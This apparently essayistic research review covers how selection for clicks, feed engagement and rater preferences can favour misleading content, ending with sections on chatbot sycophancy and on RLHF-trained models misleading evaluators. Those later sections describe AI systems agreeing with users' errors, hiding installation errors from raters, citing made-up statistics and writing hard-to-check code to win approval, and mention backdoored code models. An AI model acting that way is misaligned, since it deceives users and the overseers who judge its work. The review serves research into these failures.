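Some experiments have measured readers' beliefs, although they didn't use headlines that had won a click test. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave people articles whose headlines stressed a secondary point instead of the main one. With factual articles, these headlines mostly impaired memory. *How headlines sometimes matter* (StatsChat, 2014) quotes a New Yorker account that readers found it easier to remember a fall in burglaries that matched the headline than an opposing trend that the headline left out. Their inferences stayed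 sound because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to correct for it. By contrast, according to the summary in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021), people who read an opinion piece under a misleading headline did less inferential reasoning.

Molina and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Tannenbaum, in which three groups read the same trial report under different headlines. One headline suggested guilt, one suggested innocence, and one was neutral. Readers tended to reach the verdict their headline suggested.

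Everyone in these experiments was given the article to read, but most people who see a headline online do not open the article. At Upworthy, nearly 99% of impressions ended without a click. Molina and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter which found that nearly 60% of shared links were never clicked.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Serra-Garcia (2025), in *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*. In it, 149 freelance writers wrote 595 summaries of scientific studies, each with a headline and about three sentences. Every writer could earn a $5 bonus. One group earned it if a reader could answer questions about the research, another if a reader chose to read more, and a third if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

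Writers who aimed for clicks or shares included fewer accurate facts about the research, especially about its methods, but did not make more false statements. They added their own material to make the findings feel relevant, with phrases such as "you will learn how to sleep better". Their summaries raised the share of readers who clicked for details from 20% to 24% or 25%, and those who clicked learned more as a result. But among people who saw only a summary, those given a summary written for clicks or shares scored six to seven percentage points lower on questions about the research than those given one written to inform. When people could click, the gains among clickers roughly cancelled this loss for summaries written to win clicks, but left a small overall loss for those written to be shared.

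Readers who did not click also came away with mistaken beliefs. They were more likely to think that a study's participants were representative of the US population. People were also more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended what the study suggested after reading summaries written for clicks, although the findings were only suggestive in four cases out of five. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have missed this, because the summaries misled mainly by leaving things out.

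This supports the idea that competing for clicks can mislead people even when nobody writes anything false. But the writers knew what would earn the bonus and wrote accordingly, so the experiment tests how producers respond to evaluators, not which of several honestly written summaries a click test would keep. The balance between gains and losses would probably be worse on a site like Upworthy, where far fewer than one reader in five clicks through to the details.

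Serra-Garcia repeated the writing task with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It produced 360 summaries under different instructions, and these were broadly similar to the professionals' summaries, both in their text and in their effects on readers. The model was instructed to attract attention but was not trained on clicks, so this shows that a language model can write in the same style when asked. It does not show whether training on clicks would produce that style without the instruction.

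### Clickbait that fails

There is a good deal of evidence that clickbait often doesn't work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier comparisons of curiosity-gap headlines with ordinary summaries. The curiosity-gap headlines did significantly worse in three and better in two, with no clear difference in the other four. In two experiments by Molina and colleagues, clickbait made readers no more curious than other headlines did.

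Researchers don't agree on what clickbait is. When Molina and colleagues ran four automatic classifiers on the same headlines, the results agreed only 47% of the time. Developers had trained some such classifiers on headlines that people had labelled one by one, and others on the assumption that everything from certain websites is clickbait. Classifiers trained on that assumption may learn to recognise a publisher more than a style. Ottaviani and colleagues distinguish clickbait as a style, with teasing pronouns and odd punctuation, from clickbait as whatever gets the most clicks. A New York Times headline could get the most clicks even if it were written in a plain style.

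This evidence counts against the claim that teasing headlines always attract readers. It is weaker evidence against evaluator-driven deception, because publishers who use click tests drop styles that fail and keep whatever wins. If a misleading headline in a sober style gets more clicks, it will win the test, and a clickbait classifier may not detect it.

Click tests would correct themselves if misled readers lost trust in a publisher and stopped clicking. There are some signs of this. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell sharply over Upworthy's history, with the odds of a click about 27% lower for each standard deviation later that a story appeared. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. This effect is much larger than any of the effects of wording, but it applies equally to every headline in a test, so it doesn't change which one wins. Upworthy's traffic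 also fell, from over 80 million monthly visitors to 20 million in November 2014, after Facebook began to demote stories that readers left soon after clicking. Sharing of curiosity-gap headlines fell too, after further changes at Facebook in 2017. Because Facebook was showing such stories to fewer people, we can't tell from either drop how much readers' own tastes had changed.

Experiments on trust have had mixed results. The Engaging News Project found that headlines phrased as questions drew more negative reactions than traditional ones, but teasing headlines that referred forward to the story did not. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* describes experiments with two groups, one recruited from a paid online panel and the other through Facebook advertisements. Participants read the same article about jobs under either a plain headline, such as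 "Trump economic policies working", or a version that added that Democrats wouldn't like the news. The addition had no detectable effect on trust in the media, dislike of the other party, or memory for the article. But both versions made the same claim about the economy, so the experiments tested emotional wording, not misleading content. Reading a single article also can't show how years of disappointing headlines might affect readers.

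### Headline tests at the New York Times

A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has more reason to care whether readers are satisfied after they click. The New York Times tests homepage headlines by showing each of two versions to half the readers for about half an hour, then keeping the one that attracted more readers. For *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021), the blogger tjcx collected the homepage's headlines every five minutes for three weeks. About 29% of articles had more than one headline, and one had eight, the maximum. The share of articles tested was lower than 29%, because some changes only corrected a typing error or updated a developing story. The selection pressure is therefore weak compared with that at Upworthy, which tested packages for every article.

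tjcx suggests that the paper holds back because 62% of its revenue came from subscriptions and only 27% from advertising, and a homepage full of clickbait might put subscribers off. That is plausible, since a subscriber who keeps feeling let down can cancel, and a cancellation reflects what the reader thought of the articles. It is still a guess about one newspaper, and habit or professional pride could explain the restraint equally well. Subscriptions don't remove the incentive either, because people usually have to click on some articles before they decide to subscribe.

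The tests the paper did run seemed to favour drama. In the examples that tjcx chose, a headline describing Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, as under attack was changed to describe him as under siege. For Oprah Winfrey's interview with Meghan Markle, the earlier headlines summarised the interview better than the later one, which was about Markle's suicidal thoughts. These took up about five minutes of a two-hour programme. The later headline was true but stressed a secondary point, like the headlines in the experiment by Ecker and colleagues. Only people who went past the homepage and read the article could correct the impression it gave.

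## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

An editor who tests headlines picks one headline for all visitors, while the software behind a social media feed selects posts separately for each user, before the user has seen any of them. It predicts how the user would respond to each candidate post, using models trained on people's past behavior. These models do much the same job as the reward model in preference tuning.

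Selection pressure is higher in a ranked feed than it was at Upworthy, where editors picked one package out of four or five. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026, describes software that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps the 50 with the best scores and shows the user 35.

### How a post gets its score

Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Models estimate the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

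score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The 2026 version has about sixty such terms. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists some of the weights: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Actions such as muting the author have negative weights.

Suppose a water company tests forty taps in a town and finds slightly too much lead in two of them. One post reports this accurately, and another claims that the company is poisoning the whole town and hiding it. The table shows invented probabilities that one user will take each action, and what each action adds to a post's score under X's August weights, leaving out the other terms.

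| Action | Weight | Accurate post: probability | Accurate post: points | False post: probability | False post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.3% | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.20 | | 0.35 |

The false post ranks first only because the user is more likely to reply to it. The user is less likely to like it or copy its link. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 and changed nothing else, the accurate post would rank first, with a score of 0.16 to the false post's 0.15. The two posts would tie at a reply weight of 1.25.

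The formula has a single term for replies, whatever they contain, so someone who would reply "this is false, here are the results" raises the post's score as much as someone who would reply in agreement. The people best able to spot an error may therefore help it spread by correcting it, whereas in a click test, readers who recognize a misleading headline can choose not to click.

Users can also mark a post "not interested", which had a weight of −43.2 in August. The false post would lose its lead if the user were 0.35 percentage points more likely to mark it this way than the accurate one, but users have little reason to mark a post they believe.

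These weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to the number of likes or reports a post already has. Rare actions need large weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise barely affect the total. X's weight for reporting a post is −234, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this doesn't mean one report cancels 468 likes, as some people concluded.

The software then adjusts the totals. If the user doesn't follow the author, it multiplies the post's score by 0.75, which would still leave the false post ahead at 0.26. If the user and the author follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20, so the false post would score 1.10, more than five times the accurate post's 0.20.

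Companies change these weights. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 13.5 points, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. In December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X had begun to check for labels on posts that push people to reply. According to X, a post with this label gets no points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that X had switched this step on. Without its reply points, the false post in the example would score 0.10 and lose. But the label might not apply to that post, because it makes an alarming claim without asking anyone to reply.

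Researchers can't determine from the published weights how often false posts outrank other posts, because that also depends on the predicted probabilities. Twitter withheld the trained models that produce these probabilities because they would reveal private data about users, so researchers have to compare the posts the feed shows.

### What Twitter's ranking added

A ranked feed might be full of angry posts only because of whom its user chose to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues accounted for this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 American users' ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet.

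The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the ranked tweets, users felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, at least for the moment.

The results for satisfaction were mixed. When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for politics, what held users' attention differed from what they said they wanted.

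Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a good deal, and users did not get more tweets from their own side. The pool was small and the ranking algorithm had chosen half of it, so a platform choosing from thousands of tweets might get different results.

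The researchers did not check whether the tweets were accurate, so none of these outcomes measures falsehood. Thinking more carefully about what they want doesn't give users information they lacked, so a user who believes that the water company is poisoning the town may sincerely want more posts about it.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offer an explanation for the gap between engagement and satisfaction in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they want. The platform tries to maximise users' real benefit but can observe only their engagement. Some users have long sessions and get very little out of them. Some changes to the platform raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit "cold turkey".

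A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose a user opens an app to read one post that is worth 10 points to them on reflection. After each post, impulse keeps them scrolling with probability p, so they read 1/(1 − p) posts on average. Each post after the first subtracts 0.5 points, because they would rather be doing something else. They know this about themselves and open the app only if the visit is worthwhile on average.

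With p = 0.9, the user reads ten posts and comes away 5.5 points better off. If the platform then makes its posts harder to stop reading and p rises to 0.95, the user reads twenty posts but gains only 0.5 points. In an A/B test measuring posts read, the new version would look twice as good. The platform's figures would keep improving until p reached 0.96, when an average visit would last twenty-five posts and leave the user two points worse off, leading them to delete the app.

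Longer sessions would have left the user better off if the extra posts had been worth reading. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, rising engagement can help or harm users, depending on how the content is changing, and the platform can't tell which from engagement alone.

The model is about whether users benefit, so it does not predict that feeds will favour false posts. It would apply to a false post if people replied to it on impulse and later wished they hadn't seen it. It also assumes that users' considered preferences are the right standard, which is reasonable when the harm is wasted time but less so when it is a false belief the user never discovers.

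### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family. Internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal also describe a worry that comments, likes and reshares had been falling throughout 2017 (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*).

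Facebook measured the change with a points system. A like was worth one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment thirty. These points were then multiplied by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends or strangers. A post could score well by starting an argument, as in the water example.

Engagement partly recovered. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users felt that their feeds had got worse, although users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

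Facebook's researchers also noted in their memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". By itself, this is only a correlation. They also tested one part of the formula, called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. When Facebook reduced this effect for posts about civic and health matters, less false content spread. This is a real example of changing one weight in the table, and it is the most direct evidence here that engagement weights can favour false posts. The Journal does not report how large the reduction was or how Facebook identified false content.

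Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. By then the company knew about at least part of the problem, so it is harder to describe what followed as unintended.

Facebook disputed the broader criticism. A spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that certain partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said research showed that interacting with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Both points are compatible with the narrower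 claim in the memos that the formula helped certain kinds of post to spread.

### Creators copy what the feed rewards

The ranking software described so far selects among posts that already exist. A second selection process begins when creators see which posts did well and write more like them. Either process can happen without the other. A ranker could rank angry posts higher while creators ignored the results, and people could copy popular posts on a site with no ranking.

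Publishers and political parties noticed the effects of Facebook's change. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One example was BuzzFeed's own list of things that nearly all white people were supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti wrote that the new formula also rewarded "fad/junky science", and that staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works".

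These accounts come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% after the change, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own nastiness. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise came during the fifteen months after clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway.

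In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 ordinary users and used a classifier to find those that expressed moral outrage. When the likes and shares a user received for outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate controlled for the user's number of followers, how often they tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received, but it can't show that the feedback on outrage caused the increase.

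To test that, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated version of Twitter. In each of thirty rounds, participants posted either an outraged or a neutral political tweet and tried to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more and more often. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. This suggests that creators could learn different habits under a different ranking formula. However, the researchers told participants to seek likes, and many real users post for other reasons.

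The outcome throughout was expressed outrage, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Some of the tweets used to train the classifier were about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane, and footage showed the passenger being injured. Others were about a confrontation in Washington. Later footage showed that the confrontation was more complicated than it had first seemed, and several news outlets issued retractions.

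Creators mostly see approval. Twitter, for example, displayed likes and shares but not how many people disliked a post. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) simulated people who learn from such feedback and found that they generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could not see negative reactions. Brady and colleagues' data partly fit this: users consistently responded to more approval than usual, but their response to less approval varied between the two groups studied. Here too, the outcome is more extreme opinions, which need not rest on false claims.

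In the Price equation, the ranker's choices belong to the selection term and creators' changes to the transmission term. Creators who exaggerate what worked raise the misleading share, whereas the sub-editor who corrected winning headlines lowered it. Suppose selection again raises the misleading share from 10% to 18.2%, and creators then turn a tenth of the surviving honest posts into misleading ones. The next round would start with 26.4% of posts misleading.

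### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

If engagement ranking strongly affected people's political attitudes, removing it should change them. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. Milli and colleagues report that Guess's team found no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other party) between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Other studies have not found that ranking changes people's beliefs in the long term either.

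This is good evidence against the claim that a few months of engagement ranking make individual users much more hostile to their opponents. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users did feel worse about the other side, but they answered immediately after reading each tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted.

The election experiment tested only the first of the two selection processes. It changed the participants' feeds, but publishers and politicians were still writing for everyone else's ranked feeds, and their posts appeared in the chronological feeds too. If creators had already made their posts angrier or less accurate, both groups would have seen those posts. Milli and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, and they note that the long-term effect of ranking on content could be larger than the one they measured. Ranking also influences whom people follow, which affects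 what a chronological feed contains.

Facebook had already changed its 2018 formula before Guess and colleagues ran their experiment. It had reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts in spring 2020, so their comparison may understate the effect of the original formula. Switching to chronological order removes any such corrections along with the engagement weights, so the new feed won't necessarily contain fewer false posts.

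Affective polarization is a poor measure of whether people have been misled. A user could come to believe falsely that the water company was poisoning the town without feeling any differently about Democrats or Republicans. To detect such beliefs, researchers would have to ask users about specific claims that fact-checkers had found to be false. To include the effect on creators, they would have to change the feed for a whole community, including its publishers and politicians, and wait long enough for people to adapt.

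## Chatbots trained on raters' preferences

Raters who compare chatbot responses should be harder to mislead than people scrolling through a feed, because they read both responses and judge them deliberately. But they often can't check the facts, and training can turn a small, consistent mistake in their choices into a large one.

Suppose a user says they think muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks if that's right. Some of the chatbot's responses agree, and the rest explain that muscle can't turn into fat. If raters pick the agreeing response in 56% of comparisons, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will score it ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points, higher. This gap is called the reward tilt. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by e^(0.24β), where β is the selection pressure. If 10% of responses agreed with the user before training, 12% will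 agree at β = 1, 27% at β = 5 and 55% at β = 10. At β = 10, the chatbot therefore misinforms most users who ask this way, even though raters picked the wrong answer only slightly more than half the time. If they had picked the correction 56% of the time instead, the share of agreeing responses would have fallen to about 1% at β = 10.

### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all tended to defer to users who were wrong. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are now outdated, but later work still builds on the paper's attempt to find the cause of this deference.

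All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked at which features of a response raters prefer. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being picked when the other features were equal.

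Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which is why the muscle example uses 56%. Raters also favoured truthful responses. When a user is mistaken, these two preferences conflict, and the regression can't show which response raters would choose on a particular question.

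To test that conflict directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote responses that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. They scored these with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The agreeing response scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while the agreeing responses were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing response usually scored lower than a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

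Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 candidates made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. It already did both when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

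In a further test, the researchers told a model to agree with users, generated 4,096 responses to each prompt, and had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best one, to see whether it would choose a response that corrected the user. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose an agreeing response about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 responses corrected the user in those cases. The reward model's own mistakes account for the other 50 percentage points.

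### From raters' choices to reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias among raters produces a reward tilt. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, can't do it. Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing response against a correcting one, change how the reward model scores one group relative to the other. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. The bias is then

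B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs.

If the raters' choices fit the formula that the reward model uses, the reward tilt equals B.

Agreeing responses can win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. To fit such lopsided losses, a reward model has to assign the absurd response a very low score, which pulls down the average for agreeing responses. The tilt therefore cannot be predicted just from how often raters side with the user.

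Raters' choices rarely fit the formula exactly. The tilt is still at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)) if the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by ε on average and both the real and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of one percentage point, the correction term is about 0.11, so a bias equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons is enough to guarantee a tilt towards agreement.

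Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

They measured how often reward models favour responses that agree with a user's mistake. For each of several thousand factual prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They then scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher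 when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Some of that tilt may come from style. The researchers got the two sets of responses by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive instructions may have produced warmer, more confident prose. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so a reward model that gives encouraging prose higher scores would show a tilt even if agreement with the user had no effect on its scores.

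The tilt still predicted how selection would affect sycophancy. The researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N on ordinary responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some success was expected, because the covariance formula implies this result and the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the responses. But the test shows that a tilt measured on artificial responses carries over to ordinary ones. An RLHF-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, though a single pair of models can't show that reward tilt was the reason.

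### When agreement is appropriate

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked how much of this preference is for agreeing with users who are wrong. They used an automated grader to judge both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test items. They applied it to three public datasets: the Anthropic data used by Sharma's team, votes from the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries to capture diverse values.

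The table gives the chance that the preferred response agreed more than its rival, minus the chance that it agreed less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

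Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with users who were right. Preferred responses in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree when they should have objected, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference. These results are evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery.

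Chatbot Arena's +23.4 for invalid moral claims is the main exception. Its voters judge answers to their own questions, so the figure fits Shapira's conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters. The preference for agreement grew with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data. Training on one of these datasets rather than another could therefore produce a quite different reward tilt.

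If raters prefer responses that agree with users who are right, and most users in the data make valid claims, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it on a reward model.

They did test automated judges, which many developers now use in place of some human raters. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each one. After 1,000 training steps on a small Llama model, emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Because the researchers selected values they expected to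 cause sycophancy, the result shows that well-meant instructions can bias an automated judge towards sycophantic responses, but not how often they do.

Raters' working conditions might also affect their choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress could shift raters' choices in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but report no data.

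### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons correctly can still reward a misleading output if they can't see everything the model did. This matters more now that chatbots work as agents, running commands and reading web pages that the rater never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case mathematically.

In their model, an agent does something, the rater sees part of it, and the rater forms a belief about the rest. The rater then scores what they saw by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these scores as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is can be written as

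apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If the policy that is really best and the one that looks best differ in both true and apparent value, switching to the better-looking policy raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left side of the equation goes up. The right side can go up only if raters overestimate the agent's work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues define two corresponding failures. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the best one and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, a policy does worse than the best one and raters underestimate it less, because the policy puts effort into showing its work. They prove that a policy trained this way must have at least one of the two failures, provided that what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance.

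One of their examples is an agent that installs CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages. With invented numbers, suppose that:

- the installation works half the time, and success is worth 6 points to the user;
- not trying is worth 0;
- a failure with a visible error message is worth −5;
- a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

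Trying openly is worth 0.5 points on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0. But when the installation fails with errors hidden, the rater sees a log with no mention of CUDA. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, they value that log at −0.6. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 2.7 points on average, far more than trying openly, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. RLHF would favor trying openly only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

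Too much suspicion causes the other failure. In a second example, the agent installs a package that prints nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who suspects that the agent skipped this step will prefer a run with a long, detailed log, although the user would rather not have one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

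More ratings wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number. Skipping the reward model and training directly on the comparisons wouldn't help either. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved could correct for what they can't see, but raters are usually needed because nobody knows that yet. In the paper's experiments, which use simulated raters and these toy tasks, the agents switched strategy almost exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how often real chatbots hide their failures.

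### The dispute over RLHF and misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no intention to deceive, makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. The paper, which appeared at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on real people.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a reading question and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers trained the model in two ways, with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments and with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was programming. A pilot study had found that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two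 easiest tests for the problem.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers could consult the passage but had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers checked the judgments against labels from people who had no time limit or from full sets of tests.

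| Training | Change in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the paper's main figures, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming. These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

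The trained reading model cited made-up statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on tests. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

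Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

Their last experiment tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the problem. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF-trained programming model, they did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the trigger causes a distinct change in the first model's internal activity, while the RLHF model's activity may not indicate that its program is wrong.

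A year later, at ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the original work, but noticed that their trained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found two likely reasons in the original code.

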